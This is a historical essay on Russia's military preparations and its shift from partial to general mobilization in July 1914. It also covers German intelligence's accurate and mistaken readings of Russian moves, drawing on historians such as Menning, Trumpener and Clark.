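| 28 July | 4 |
| 29 July | 1 |
| 30 July | 18 |
| 31 July | 35 |

The count is incomplete because it depends on which soldiers the Germans happened to capture. But the jump comes on 30 July, after the order for partial mobilization, and there is no sign of a large movement building up before it. On 29 July Russian reservists were still working in coal mines in German Silesia. By the book's own account, Russian infantry had come close to war strength only in February and March, when it had four trained classes in barracks. The army had since sent part of the oldest class home.

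Menning and the British historian Anthony Heywood therefore seem to be right that there was no mass call-up before the end of July. As Tarasov summarizes it, they also showed that Russia neither ordered units to the frontier nor moved them there by rail on 24 and 25 July. But some units did move from 26 July, because the regulation required cavalry and infantry to cover the border. The force that reached Wirballen on 27 July was only 300 men and a battery, in three trains. German reports of 29 July described a larger movement, with three regiments leaving Kishinev and much of the Kiev garrison heading for the Austrian frontier. If those reports were accurate, Russia was doing more than screening its border with Austria-Hungary, but much less than concentrating an army there.

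The German book also treats earlier measures as part of a hidden mobilization, including a March 1914 ban on exporting riding horses and the purchase of 400 locomotives. By that standard, almost any rearmament programme would count as hidden mobilization.

### Whether it escalated the crisis

Christopher Clark writes in *The Sleepwalkers* that the measures were "highly likely (if not certain)" to escalate the crisis and that they greatly increased the likelihood of a general war. His criticism applies whether or not the measures are called mobilization. Trachtenberg agrees with him in the forum by Jervis and colleagues. He compares the crisis to a poker game in which Russia had raised the stakes dramatically, because its measures would let it mobilize faster and so pressure Germany to act sooner.

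The orders support this criticism of the Period Preparatory to War. Russia started both lists of measures on the first day, applied them on the German frontier, and told its officers to keep quiet about them. The criticism is weaker for the council of 24 July, because its decision on mobilization still depended on events and on the emperor's consent. Trachtenberg himself thinks Dobrorolsky went too far in saying that these decisions had already made war certain.

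According to Tarasov, Dominic Lieven believes that diplomats could still decide Europe's fate for several more days. Russia's advice to Serbia to let the Austro-Hungarian army in is good evidence for this, because a government set on war would have had little reason to give such advice to a country it was protecting. Trachtenberg notes that the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was dismayed by the advice and called it an "abdication". Russia may have been playing for time, as its planners had recommended in 1912, but offering up Serbian territory would have been a large concession for a few days' delay.

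Lieven also uses Dobrorolsky's memoir to show how hard Russian leaders found the decision for general mobilization. The navy minister was astonished by the order and protested that the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany. He would hardly have been so surprised if the government had chosen a European war five days earlier.

These positions are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests, because a government can leave diplomacy open and still take steps that give its neighbour less time to use it. Menning is mostly right about what the measures were, and Clark about the risk they carried.

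### How much time Russia gained

Russia began preparing on 26 July, five days before the first day of its general mobilization on 31 July. This saved it less than five days, because the slowest steps in a mobilization determine how long the whole process takes. Reservists could not set out until they received their notices, which came on 30 July in the four districts of the partial mobilization and on 31 July elsewhere. A regiment that had shod its horses and loaded its carts by 28 July still had to wait for its reservists, and then for its trains, because the railways could run only a limited number a day.

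Some measures removed likely causes of delay. The regulation required district staffs to send units their rail plans in sealed packets, post officers at the main junctions and prepare stations to feed the troops. Recalling regiments from camp also helped, since reservists would otherwise have arrived at barracks while the regiments' officers and men were still away. But the staff's estimate of thirteen to fifteen days probably assumed that regiments would start from their barracks. If so, the recall mainly prevented delays to that timetable and did little to shorten it.

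Any estimate of the time Russia gained has to be inferred from the orders, and one or two days for the main armies seems reasonable. The next table combines that guess with the Russian staff's 1913 figures, which gave Germany twelve days to prepare against Russia. It counts 2 August, the day after Germany's order, as the first day of German mobilization.

| Assumption | Russia ready | Germany ready |
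|---|---|---|
| Both countries start on 31 July, with no Russian preparation | 12–14 August | 11 August |
| Actual starting dates, with no gain from preparation | 12–14 August | 13 August |
| Actual starting dates, with one or two days gained | 10–13 August | 13 August |

If both countries had started mobilizing on the same day, Germany would have been ready one to three days before Russia. A Russian gain of one or two days from preparation would have left Germany somewhere between two days ahead and one day behind. But Russia's earlier start gained it two days by itself, at least as much as all the preparation before it. These figures come from planned timetables, and the real armies were slower. The Russian First Army did not cross into East Prussia in force until 17 August, the eighteenth day of its mobilization.

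Small gains in time still mattered to the planners. In the 1912 document about lulling the enemy's fears, a commission planning for the front against Austria-Hungary wrote that Russia must take such measures if they could gain "a few days". The passage concerned delaying the fighting while the armies assembled, not the Period Preparatory to War, but German planners had just as much reason to care about a few days.

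The frontier troops gained more than the main armies did. The cavalry needed few reservists, so it could use nearly all of the five days to get into position. German observers across the border were therefore watching the part of the Russian army that was furthest ahead in its preparations.

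## Why mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone gave way to general mobilization

Sazonov wanted a military measure that would frighten Vienna without threatening Berlin, and the partial mobilization that the Council of Ministers had approved in principle on 24 July seemed to meet that need. Russia would mobilize thirteen corps in the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts and leave out Warsaw and Vilna, the districts facing Germany. Officers in Galicia would see an army forming across the frontier, while the Russian regiments opposite East Prussia would remain at peace strength.

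Russian ministers found it hard to do nothing, partly because Russia had backed down in 1909. Its army was in no state to fight, so it accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia the previous autumn. The Russian press called this a "diplomatic Tsushima", after the battle in which Japan had destroyed a Russian fleet. Walsh (2016), in *The Russian Army and the Conduct of Operations in 1914*, cites Count Thurn, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in St Petersburg during the Balkan crises of 1912–13. Thurn warned at the time that Russian leaders badly needed peace but would accept an almost hopeless war rather than suffer another humiliation. A partial mobilization looked like a way to stand firm without starting a European war.

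Early Russian mobilization might also have helped Serbia directly. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, could send his main force either against Serbia or against Russia in Galicia. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, he had told his government that he must know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. Until then he could stop or reroute the trains without losing much time. If Russia mobilized early enough, it could draw much of his army away from Serbia before any Russian soldier crossed the border.

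Mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary, away from the German border, could still bring in Austria-Hungary's ally, Germany. Rauchensteiner writes that Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, thought the only possible answer to a Russian partial mobilization was complete mobilization by both Austria-Hungary and Germany.

### What the plan lost by leaving out Warsaw

Russia's war plan had changed direction two years earlier. In the 1910 version, as Walsh describes it, four armies faced East Prussia and only one faced Austria-Hungary, and Russia effectively gave up Poland at the outset so that it could mobilize in safety. The 1912 revision was more aggressive. It had two variants, G in case Germany attacked Russia first and A in case Germany sent most of its army to France. The staff thought A much more likely. In September 1913 it also split the Third Army to create an Eighth,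 so by July 1914 Schedule 19A placed the six main armies like this:

| Armies | Where they assembled | Main enemy |
|---|---|---|
| First and Second | Near Shavli and Kovno, and along the Neman, Narev and Western Bug rivers | Germany |
| Fourth and Fifth | Warsaw district, around Ivangorod, Lublin and Kholm | Austria-Hungary |
| Third and Eighth | Kiev district, around Dubno and Proskurov | Austria-Hungary |

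Two of the four armies for use against Austria-Hungary, the Fourth and Fifth, were thus to assemble in the Warsaw district and take the leading part in the attack. According to Menning, they were to cut through the Austro-Hungarian forces in Galicia from west to east while the Third Army advanced from the Kiev district to meet them. Most of the troops in the Fourth and Fifth came from the Moscow and Kazan districts. The partial mobilization would have called up those men but left the Warsaw district on a peace footing.

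According to Frantz, Dobrorolsky, the head of the mobilization section, told Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, on 24 July that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone would force the staff to improvise an entirely new deployment and leave the whole northern border of Galicia open. That stretch of frontier had worried the Russians most in 1912. The threat to Vienna would therefore have been much weaker than the figure of thirteen corps implied.

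Russia's margin over Austria-Hungary was thin even under the full plan. Sergeev gives 728 Russian battalions for the Austro-Hungarian front and the staff's estimate of 625 to 673 for the enemy, a lead of 55 to 103. A Russian corps normally had 32 battalions, so if the two corps stationed near the Lublin–Kholm railway had stayed at peace strength, Russia would have had 64 fewer battalions ready to fight. That loss would have exceeded Russia's lead if the higher estimate of enemy strength was correct.

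The Fourth Army posed a separate problem because its destination depended on what Germany did. Variant G sent it to the German front, but a deployment against Austria-Hungary alone would have committed it to the south before the Russian staff knew where the German army was going.

After the scare of 1912, the General Staff had over a year to write a schedule for a war with Austria-Hungary alone but never did. *War Planning and Initial Operations in the Russian Context* (2009), Menning's chapter in a book edited by Hamilton and Herwig, puts much of the blame for such gaps on the Russian form of government. Nobody below the emperor had enough authority to make diplomats and soldiers plan together. The foreign minister could favour a partial mobilization without knowing that the staff had no timetable for one.

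Dobrorolsky wrote that the staff planned to change the system by the end of 1914 so that each district could mobilize on its own. If that reform had been completed on time and the crisis had come six months later, Russia might have been able to carry out a partial mobilization, at least as far as calling up the men.

### One corps under two orders

The general order followed the partial one by about eighteen hours, so no corps went through the collision that the staff feared. But Schedule 19A makes it possible to estimate what would have happened if the general order had come a week or two after the partial one, using an imaginary corps of the Moscow district that belonged to the Fifth Army and was due to assemble near Kholm.

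In a partial mobilization, some of the reservists reporting to depots around Moscow would belong to the local corps and others to regiments elsewhere. Frantz explains that the Moscow and Kazan districts lay in the Russian heartland and supplied reservists to the rest of the army. Regiments in the west would need these men in a general mobilization but would not yet be mobilizing. Depot officers could send the extra men home, keep them waiting, or use them to fill gaps in local units. The choice would matter little until general mobilization was ordered, when a regiment near the German frontier could find its reservists back on their farms or serving in other units.

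Once the corps has its men and horses, its timetable sends it by train to Kholm, in the district that the ministers have left out of the partial mobilization to avoid alarming Germany. The arrival of more than 30,000 men there would alarm German observers, who could not know that the corps would later turn south. If the corps stays near Moscow instead, it is too far away to intimidate Austria-Hungary.

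That leaves the Kiev district, where the railways are already carrying the Third and Eighth Armies. To send another corps down the same lines, staff officers must find locomotives and wagons, decide which trains go first, and arrange for stations to feed the extra men and horses. They have only days to do this for several corps at once, though the ordinary schedule took them many months to prepare.

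If Russia ordered general mobilization after a partial one, the trains would no longer be where the railway schedule required. The schedule timed every train from the first day of general mobilization and was based on the wagons' peacetime locations, but many wagons would now be in the Kiev district. A corps already sent there would have to cross lines full of traffic heading for the frontier to reach Kholm. The corps in the Warsaw district, meanwhile, would have only begun to call up their men. Russia would have finished mobilizing some of its troops in the wrong place and barely started mobilizing those facing Germany.

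Partial mobilization would do much less damage to a later general mobilization if the corps had never left Moscow. The corps could board its scheduled trains for Kholm, perhaps with its regiments in better order than usual, and the main problem would be the missing reservists farther west. Changing from partial to general mobilization would be fairly easy on the first day but harder each day as the partial mobilization progressed, which gave the generals a reason to hurry the emperor.

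### What Dobrorolsky said about it

The case against partial mobilization rests largely on two accounts by Dobrorolsky. He published the first in exile in 1921. According to Tarasov, he moved to the Soviet Union in 1925, and a new version appeared in Moscow in 1929. In the 1929 version, he wrote that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay, but that having to mobilize the rest afterward might have led to a logistical disaster. He also thought that war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary was the most likely outcome because the two were such close allies.

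Tarasov presents Dobrorolsky's 1929 statement as a clarification of his earlier account, which historians have used to argue that partial mobilization was impossible. But the earlier account seems to have contained the same condition. Frantz, who summarized it soon after it came out, reports Dobrorolsky as saying that an improvised partial mobilization would have had the gravest consequences if general mobilization still proved necessary a few days later. Dobrorolsky was therefore fairly consistent on the technical point, even though he wrote first for Russian exiles and later for Soviet readers. In 1929 he added a plain statement that partial mobilization was feasible as a first step.

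The argument for general mobilization depended on a forecast about Germany. A railway officer could say with authority how a second mobilization order would affect the timetable, but he had no special knowledge of whether Russia would have to give one. Frantz made this objection at the time. He accepted the military reasoning but rejected its assumption that the Central Powers were set on war and would not wait until Russia had finished its army reforms in 1915. Frantz had his own reasons for defending Germany's intentions, but he was right that the argument needed a political premise as well as a technical one. The alliance between Berlin and Vienna made the political premise reasonable, though far from certain.

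Dobrorolsky is less convincing when he writes that the "ill-fated idea" of partial mobilization had no supporters among the military. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, had proposed a limited mobilization in November 1912. On 24 July 1914 Yanushkevich sent for the papers on the four-district plan, and he came round to Dobrorolsky's view only afterwards. Neither man would have wanted this remembered after the war. Dobrorolsky seems to have been writing partly to protect the honour of the General Staff.

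The much-translated line that the war was already decided uses the Russian word *predreshena*, roughly "predetermined". The French translation has "chose décidée" and the German one "beschlossene Sache". Working from these translations, McMeekin wrote "already a settled matter" and Clark wrote "already a decided thing".

The Russian word comes from the verb for "decide", so the translators had some basis for writing of a decision. But an outcome can be a foregone conclusion without anyone having decided on it, and one impersonal verb is weak evidence for Tarasov's suggestion that Dobrorolsky had Germany in mind. Dobrorolsky also did not sit in the Council of Ministers, so his words are not eyewitness evidence of a decision for war there, however they are translated.

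McMeekin has used this testimony in two ways. *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011) treats partial mobilization as an unworkable plan that misled Russia's leaders, so that a mistake by Yanushkevich, "if it was one", set off the catastrophe. *July 1914*, published two years later, treats it as a diplomatic trick to convince France and above all Britain that Russia was giving Germany no excuse for war. These explanations are hard to combine, because ministers who wrongly believed the plan could work were not using it as a trick, at least until someone told them the truth.

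Dobrorolsky's account fits the first explanation better. He describes Sazonov as an optimist who pressed for partial mobilization because he believed it would do good, and who did not give up hope until 28 July.

### How the Russian staff counted Austria-Hungary's corps

While Sazonov was trying to send Vienna a limited threat, Russian intelligence officers were overestimating Austria-Hungary's mobilization. On 28 July they counted thirteen Austro-Hungarian corps, a figure that matches Russia's own thirteen only by coincidence. According to Rauchensteiner, the real number was eight, about half the army.

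| | Russian estimate, 27 July | Russian estimate, 28 July | Vienna's actual orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps in Galicia | 3, assumed | 3 | None yet |
| Other corps | 6, and parts of 2 more | 10 | 8 |
| Total | Up to 11 | 13 | 8 |

Most of the difference comes from the three Galician corps, which the staff assumed would mobilize secretly as they had in 1912. Menning quotes a note to the estimate of 27 July, which Sukhomlinov sent to the emperor and the Foreign Ministry. The note predicted that corps near the frontier would mobilize before any announcement, "without any doubt as the experience of the 1912 conflict indicates". New reports seemed to confirm this the next day. Some may have described real activity in the Galician garrisons, but Austria-Hungary did not order general mobilization until 31 July.

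Menning does not explain the other two corps. The staff may have counted them twice, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. On 27 July it had reports of call-up notices in the VIII and IX Corps, in Bohemia, and these may well have been the two corps it listed as partly mobilizing. On 28 July it received confirmation that the VIII and IX were mobilizing. If someone added them to the earlier list as new, the total would be thirteen: six corps mobilizing fully, two partly, the two in Bohemia, and three in Galicia. Without the double count and the Galician corps, the total is eight, which is correct.

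Russian intelligence counted thirteen Austro-Hungarian corps mobilizing when there were eight. General Nikolai Monkevits, a senior officer of the General Staff, reminded his colleagues that Agent No. 25 had put the maximum for a war with Serbia at seven. Thirteen corps therefore left six with no obvious target except Russia, while eight would have left only one, which a cautious commander might add for safety. Menning's view that the Russians responded naturally to their intelligence is fair to the officers, but a correct count would have supported a much calmer estimate.

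German diplomats had little chance to correct them. When the German ambassador brought a warning from Berlin on 29 July, Sazonov replied that the Austrians were to blame because they had mobilized eight corps. He left out Russia's own thirteen corps and two fleets, as Rauchensteiner notes. But his figure for Austria-Hungary was accurate, and well below his own General Staff's. He may have been using figures that Vienna had made public, or he may not have wanted to reveal what Russian intelligence believed. The ambassador could not tell from this conversation that Russian officers thought three-quarters of the Austro-Hungarian army was mobilizing.

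### From the warning order to general mobilization

Over the next two days Nicholas approved general mobilization, switched to partial mobilization, and then approved general mobilization again. The times in the table come mostly from Dobrorolsky's first account.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 July, mid-afternoon | News of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia reaches St Petersburg |
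| 28 July, evening | Yanushkevich sends the warning order; the staff prepares one decree for partial and one for general mobilization |
| 29 July, morning | Yanushkevich gives Dobrorolsky the order for general mobilization, with the emperor's signature |
| 29 July, daytime | Dobrorolsky collects the signatures of three ministers |
| 29 July, about 9.30 p.m. | Yanushkevich telephones the telegraph office and stops the order |
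| 29 July, around midnight | The order for partial mobilization goes out |
| 30 July, afternoon | Nicholas agrees to general mobilization |
| 30 July, shortly after 6 p.m. | The order for general mobilization goes out |

Whether the General Staff acted properly in sending the warning order depends on when it did so. Menning, citing the published Russian documents, dates the order to the evening of 28 July. Frantz knew only of a telegram to Warsaw, which he dated to 29 July but could not give an hour. He reasoned that Nicholas had probably signed the decree by then, so the General Staff had acted properly. If Menning's date is right, that defence fails, because the order went out the night before the decree was signed.

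Such a warning could also lead a commander to do more than its sender intended. In Grodno, a fortress town on the western border, General Scheidemann mobilized his II Corps on 30 July. Frantz thought Scheidemann had probably acted too soon, on his own initiative, after reading a message meant only as a warning to be ready. Frantz suspected the staff might have welcomed such haste but admitted he could not prove it.

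On 29 July the general mobilization decree needed ministers' signatures before Dobrorolsky could send it, and collecting them took nearly all day. Frantz lists the war, navy and foreign ministers as the signatories, but the third was probably the interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, since Dobrorolsky described finding him praying fervently in his office. The telegraph clerks were not ready until about 9.30 in the evening. If the signatures had come a few hours sooner, the order would have gone out before the emperor changed his mind.

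Nicholas changed the order from general to partial mobilization after a telegram from Wilhelm II. Yanushkevich passed on the Tsar's message that he took full responsibility for this decision. The military had done all they could to obtain a general mobilization, and Nicholas had decided against it. Dobrorolsky could not hide his dismay.

Nicholas's withdrawal of the general mobilization order is the best evidence that the partial mobilization was more than a show. He had already signed the order, and he stopped it against his generals' advice while the clerks were waiting to send it. He had no need to do this if he wanted the partial mobilization merely to impress Britain and France. McMeekin dates Russia's decision for a European war to the night Nicholas signed the general order, but he withdrew it the same evening, which makes it difficult to treat his signature as a final choice.

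A story later spread that Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich deceived the emperor and carried on with general mobilization after it had been cancelled. Some evidence supports it. At about 11 p.m. on 29 July, after the cancellation, a Russian Foreign Ministry official told the French ambassador that the government would mobilize thirteen corps that night and secretly begin general mobilization. Rauchensteiner also writes that only the representatives of Russia's partners learned that general mobilization had begun. The official, however, may have been passing on a decision that was already out of date.

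Dobrorolsky expressly denied that the generals had disobeyed the emperor. He was defending himself as well as them, but the timing of the call-up supports him, because reservists outside the four districts received their notices only on 31 July. Apart from the corps at Grodno, there is little evidence of a general mobilization in defiance of the emperor.

On 30 July the generals tried again, this time through Sazonov. Yanushkevich asked him to explain to Nicholas the *political* danger of partial mobilization. Wilhelm might use the delay to extract a promise of neutrality from France, then declare war while Russia was stuck halfway through its partial mobilization and unready. The argument about France was probably meant to worry Sazonov, whose whole policy depended on the French alliance. Frantz gives no evidence that France was about to promise neutrality. The argument about being caught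 halfway was stronger, because it followed from the problem with the timetable.

Nicholas resisted because he did not want the moral responsibility for "thousands and thousands of men who will be sent to their deaths". Sazonov answered that Russia had to prepare to meet a war fully armed and in the best conditions it could get, and Nicholas gave in. Sazonov had earlier defended partial mobilization as a way to keep the peace, but by this stage he treated war as likely and asked how Russia should enter it.

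Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich at once. According to Dobrorolsky, he told the general to give his orders and then "disappear for the whole day". In another version, he told him to smash his telephone. Either instruction was meant to stop Nicholas from reversing the decision a second time. Dobrorolsky puts the call at about one o'clock, which is probably too early, because Nicholas wrote in his diary that he had received Sazonov after lunch.

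Historians still argue over why the change came on 30 July. Menning thinks that by the afternoon war looked inevitable and warning signs had begun to arrive from Germany. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, the political scientist Dale Copeland goes further, arguing that Russia mobilized only because it rightly saw that Germany wanted war within days, and that the exact order of the two countries' mobilizations is a distraction. But Russian leaders showed less certainty than this implies. Nicholas had cancelled a general mobilization the night before, and on the 30th he still needed persuading.

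In *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, a German polemic, Helfferich objected that Russia had already mobilized thirteen corps on 29 July as protection against Austria-Hungary. Austro-Hungarian preparations, he argued, could not also be the reason for mobilizing the rest of the army. This objection has some force against Russia's public explanations. The figure of thirteen Austro-Hungarian corps does not support those explanations either, because the Russian staff had it by the evening of 28 July, before Nicholas chose partial mobilization.

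Helfferich's objection leaves out the Warsaw district, though. Russia needed that district to fight Austria-Hungary properly, because half the armies for that front assembled there. It could have mobilized Warsaw and left out Vilna, but Warsaw bordered Germany too, and the main purpose of the partial mobilization was to avoid mobilizing on the German frontier. Any mobilization strong enough to fight Austria-Hungary would therefore have put newly mobilized Russian corps on Germany's border.

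## What German intelligence saw and got wrong

German officers had to work out what Russia was doing from troop trains, frontier posts, consuls' telegrams and talk in St Petersburg. They noticed the Period Preparatory to War within about a day and identified it by name. But they also wrongly told their superiors that two Russian military districts were mobilizing, when neither did so until more than two days later.

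### Who was watching

Section IIIb, the intelligence service of the German General Staff, covered France and Russia and left Britain to the navy. Pöhlmann (2017), in *Abteilung III b*, describes a service short of money in an army that thought little of intelligence work. It mainly sought information on mobilization plans, the organization of foreign armies, railways, fortresses and new weapons. Spies mattered much less than people tend to assume; most of its material came from newspapers and other open sources, officers travelling under cover, and military attachés.

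German intelligence could describe the Russian army but had little chance of finding out what the Russian government meant to do with it. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Stephen Schuker argues that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed.

From 1907, Section IIIb kept permanent intelligence officers in the corps districts along the borders. Their posts were not very secret, since anyone with a copy of the army's printed rank list could identify them. According to Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976), a study of German intelligence operations in July 1914, the list showed these officers separately, just after the regular corps staff, with a note that they belonged to the Great General Staff.

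Major Bernhard von Eggeling was Germany's military attaché in St Petersburg, and General Oskar von Chelius was Wilhelm II's personal representative at the tsar's court. Chelius reported that the manoeuvres at Krasnoe Selo had suddenly stopped and that the regiments were returning to their garrisons. German consuls also reported what they saw or heard, and the consul at Kovno correctly reported that the fortress there was in a state of war.

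On 25 July Major Walter Nicolai, the head of Section IIIb, sent instructions to his border officers, and the service began sending "tension travellers" into Russia to look around and report back. It had tried this once before, in March 1914, when Russian and German newspapers were attacking each other's countries. One traveller, Stratton, an executive of the Pyrene Company in London, got back from Russia only in September, and the service's man in Stockholm then sent him in again. His handler noted that he would not work against Britain but might be available for other jobs. Another, Henoumont, had made two round trips to Warsaw by the morning of 30 July.

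The service also had resident agents in Russia, who could cable their news at once but saw only their own towns. Travellers saw more places but might have to get home before they could report.

### Gempp's history and the missing files

Much of what we know about the travellers comes from Friedrich Gempp, who in July 1914 was Section IIIb's officer in Königsberg, East Prussia. He became Nicolai's deputy during the war and afterwards ran the German army's intelligence service until 1927. In retirement he wrote a multivolume internal history, and the Allies found a rough typescript among captured German papers. Some of the service's offices had destroyed their records in 1918–19, so Gempp filled the gaps with other officers' memories and private papers.

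He was therefore writing about his own colleagues and a week when he had held one of the posts closest to Russia. Frantz, the Reichsarchiv historian of the Russian mobilization, had a similar background, having covered Russia on Nicolai's staff before the war.

Trumpener compared Gempp's account with the surviving documents and found it generally very reliable. Nicolai's circular of 25 July, for example, appears both in Gempp's text and in the papers of the Württemberg war ministers in Stuttgart. Gempp is probably reliable on dates, orders and sightings, but he is less useful as a judge of the service. His only comment on Nicolai's instructions of 26 July is that they showed a proper appreciation of the situation.

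Trumpener's work shows that the German army knew much more about Russian preparations than the published diplomatic files suggest. The editors of the German Foreign Office's collection, *Die Deutschen Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch 1914* (1921), kept quiet about espionage and printed only one of the General Staff's four intelligence summaries of 27 to 30 July, that of the 29th.

Some historians hold that the German General Staff began concrete preparations for war soon after 6 July, and Fritz Fischer thought they were complete by the 18th. If so, it is odd that the travellers set out only on about 25 July, because the German plan depended most on the speed of Russian mobilization. But this is weak evidence against this view, since a staff hiding its preparations might also have delayed sending anyone.

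### From a sighting to a summary

Section IIIb collected reports, and other sections of the General Staff assessed them. On 26 July the staff set up a special board for the crisis, made up of the Tenth Section plus one officer each from the First, Second and Third Sections and Section IIIb. Each afternoon at about four o'clock the board closed its list of reports and wrote a summary of what other countries were doing. Colonel von Griesheim signed at least three of the four summaries.

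The summary of 27 July covered eleven countries, from Russia and France to Montenegro. The General Staff gave copies to the military representatives of Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg, who also met an officer of the Prussian War Ministry twice a day. The Bavarian representative, General von Wenninger, sent extracts to Munich. *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch* (Dirr, 1925) printed his letters. Dirr was answering accusations that Bavaria had concealed the letters to protect the German General Staff, but Wenninger had written them for his minister during the crisis, with no thought of the later argument over war guilt.

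The German intelligence system was slow for such a fast-moving crisis. On the evening of 29 July, the War Ministry showed Wenninger a consular report from Moscow dated 28 July. His letter passing it on to Munich is dated 30 July. By then Russia had begun its partial mobilization.

### The false report about Kiev and Odessa

The General Staff wrote in its summary of 27 July, as Wenninger copied it, that Russia seemed to be partly mobilizing. It considered this fairly certain for the Kiev and Odessa districts and still doubtful for Moscow. It had unconfirmed reports about Warsaw and believed that Vilna had no order yet. In fact none of these districts had an order. Kiev and Odessa received theirs with the partial mobilization, around midnight on 29 July.

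Trumpener traces the mistake mainly to a report that Eggeling, the German attaché, sent on 26 July. Eggeling regarded mobilization in Kiev and Odessa as certain, in Warsaw and Moscow as doubtful, and elsewhere as improbable. Trumpener thinks Eggeling can hardly be blamed, because the French attaché believed the same and told Paris so. France was Russia's ally, so its attaché had less reason than Eggeling to suspect the worst and probably had better contacts.

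Trumpener does not say where the two men got the idea. It may have come from the Russian ministers' conditional decision of 24 July, which covered both districts. If word of the decision got out, a listener could easily have mistaken the conditional plan for an order. The regiments hurrying back from camp and the cadets receiving their commissions early would have seemed to confirm it.

The two attachés may also not have been independent witnesses, because foreigners in St Petersburg were hearing the same rumours. Early on 26 July the Bavarian envoy there telegraphed that Kiev was mobilizing, and apparently Moscow and Warsaw as well. That afternoon he was more cautious and reported mobilization as "confirmed" only for Kiev and Odessa, but this was still false.

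The General Staff gave a much better explanation in the same summary. It thought Russia had probably declared the Period Preparatory to War (*Kriegsvorbereitungsperiode*) throughout the empire. This was nearly right, though the Russian order applied only to European Russia. The staff also reported troops returning to their garrisons, frontier guards equipped for war, and soldiers reinforcing the border. These measures were all part of the Period Preparatory to War and did not require a mobilization in Kiev or Odessa. The board seems to have accepted Eggeling's report as a separate fact, when it may have been another interpretation of the same signs.

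The staff added that at some points on the border the reinforcements already gave the impression of *Grenzschutz*, which Trumpener explains as fairly weak regular army units placed along the frontier to cover the mobilization and first movements of the main force. If the impression was correct, it suggested that a mobilization was coming. The Russian frontier guards made this harder to judge because they came under the finance ministry in peacetime but were well-trained troops with a role in the army's operations. A German officer who saw them in field equipment could not easily tell whether they were border police or the army's forward units.

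### What Berlin heard from 28 to 30 July

The table compares some of the reports that reached Berlin with what Russia was doing on the same day.

| Date | German reports | Russian actions |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Consul general in Moscow: cavalry mobilized there, reservists called in, mobilization under way in Vilna | No mobilization ordered; warning order sent in the evening |
| 29 July | German embassy: preliminary preparations toward the German border; Bavarian envoy: mobilization against Austria-Hungary due that evening | General mobilization approved, then withdrawn; partial mobilization ordered around midnight |
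| 30 July | General Staff summary: a certain lull in Russian and French preparations | First day of partial mobilization; general mobilization ordered shortly after 6 p.m. |

The consul general in Moscow was far from Vilna, so he must have been passing on what he had heard. His report on Moscow itself may have been partly true, since other Germans mentioned men being called up for a hussar regiment there. He also wrote that the city's workers bitterly opposed mobilization and were determined to prevent it. Wenninger thought that if Russia kept the peace, it would only be out of fear of revolution.

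Travellers reporting what they saw at stations could not have detected Yanushkevich's warning order of 28 July, the most important Russian step that day, because it was sent by telegram between headquarters.

The diplomats did better on 29 July. At 7 p.m. the Bavarian envoy correctly reported by telegraph that the order to mobilize against Austria-Hungary would come that evening (Dirr prints the message). Learning this probably took no spying, because Russia meant the partial mobilization to frighten Vienna and so could not keep it secret. But none of the three letters that Wenninger wrote to Munich on 30 July mentioned the general mobilization that Nicholas had approved and then withdrawn on the 29th.

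That night and the next morning, Section IIIb received two reports of troop movements in the south. Henoumont, just back from Warsaw, telegraphed that he had seen "numerous troop transports from Kiev toward the Austrian border". An agent in Ukraine cabled that the 9th Infantry Division had left Poltava for Kiev.

It is hard to know what Henoumont saw. Warsaw is hundreds of miles from Kiev, so he could not have watched the trains leave unless he had travelled well beyond Warsaw. He may have seen them farther along, on the lines north of Galicia. But the incomplete count based on Russian prisoners' statements lists only one unit leaving for the frontier on 29 July, which gives some reason to doubt the word "numerous".

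The Poltava report was more informative, though it covered only one division. Under the Period Preparatory to War, most troops were to return to their permanent quarters. The 9th Division was leaving its quarters at Poltava and heading west, which looks more like an early stage of concentration. By the time Berlin read the cable, however, Russia had openly ordered the Kiev district to mobilize, so the movement no longer revealed anything new.

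Russia could recall officers, guard bridges and move some battalions by train without mobilizing, but it could not mobilize without ordering a very large number of civilians to report for duty. An observer could therefore tell mobilization from readiness by looking for call-up posters, crowds at the depots and officials taking horses. Even these signs could mislead, because Russia sometimes called up the reservists of a few counties as an exercise. They also appeared only once mobilization had begun. Before then, an observer could accurately report that the army was getting ready, but not whether it would be ordered to mobilize.

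Reports from the German frontier conflicted too. Wenninger wrote that on the morning of 30 July the General Staff still believed the Russians there had only guarded their railways. An agent of the *Norddeutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, a Berlin newspaper, insisted that the Russian frontier corps had assembled, were ready to march and had long since received their reservists. The staff underestimated the Russian measures, because cavalry and infantry had moved up to the border at several points. Its estimate was also milder than its own summary of 27 July. The agent's report was much less accurate, since there had been no general call-up.

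In its summary of 30 July, according to Wenninger, the General Staff reported a certain lull in Russian and French preparations and qualified some of its earlier reports. It still listed Kovno, Grodno, Riga, Libau, Bialystok and Vilna as reportedly under martial law. Trumpener assumes the staff wrote the summary at the usual time, about four o'clock. The order for general mobilization left St Petersburg that evening.

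The lull may have been real, because a regiment that had finished its listed tasks had little left to do until a new order arrived. German observers across the border would have struggled to tell whether the army had finished its preparations or stopped them.

This may also help explain why the German government published only the summary of 29 July after the war. In the summary of the 27th, the staff had reported a mobilization that was not happening, and in that of the 30th, it had reported a lull just before a real mobilization. Neither would have helped the official argument that Russia's preparations had forced Germany to act. But this is a guess about the editors' motives.

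### How Berlin confirmed general mobilization

Reports of Russian general mobilization began arriving from the eastern border late on 30 July. Trumpener writes that Berlin at first treated them with some scepticism. The staff had good reason to be sceptical. On 27 July it had reported a Russian mobilization that turned out not to exist, and on the afternoon of 30 July it had reported a lull. The partial mobilization had also put call-up notices and reservists on the streets of four districts, so a report of either no longer proved that Russia was mobilizing against Germany. General Scheidemann had started mobilizing his corps at Grodno on his own initiative, which could have produced convincing signs of a general mobilization before one began.

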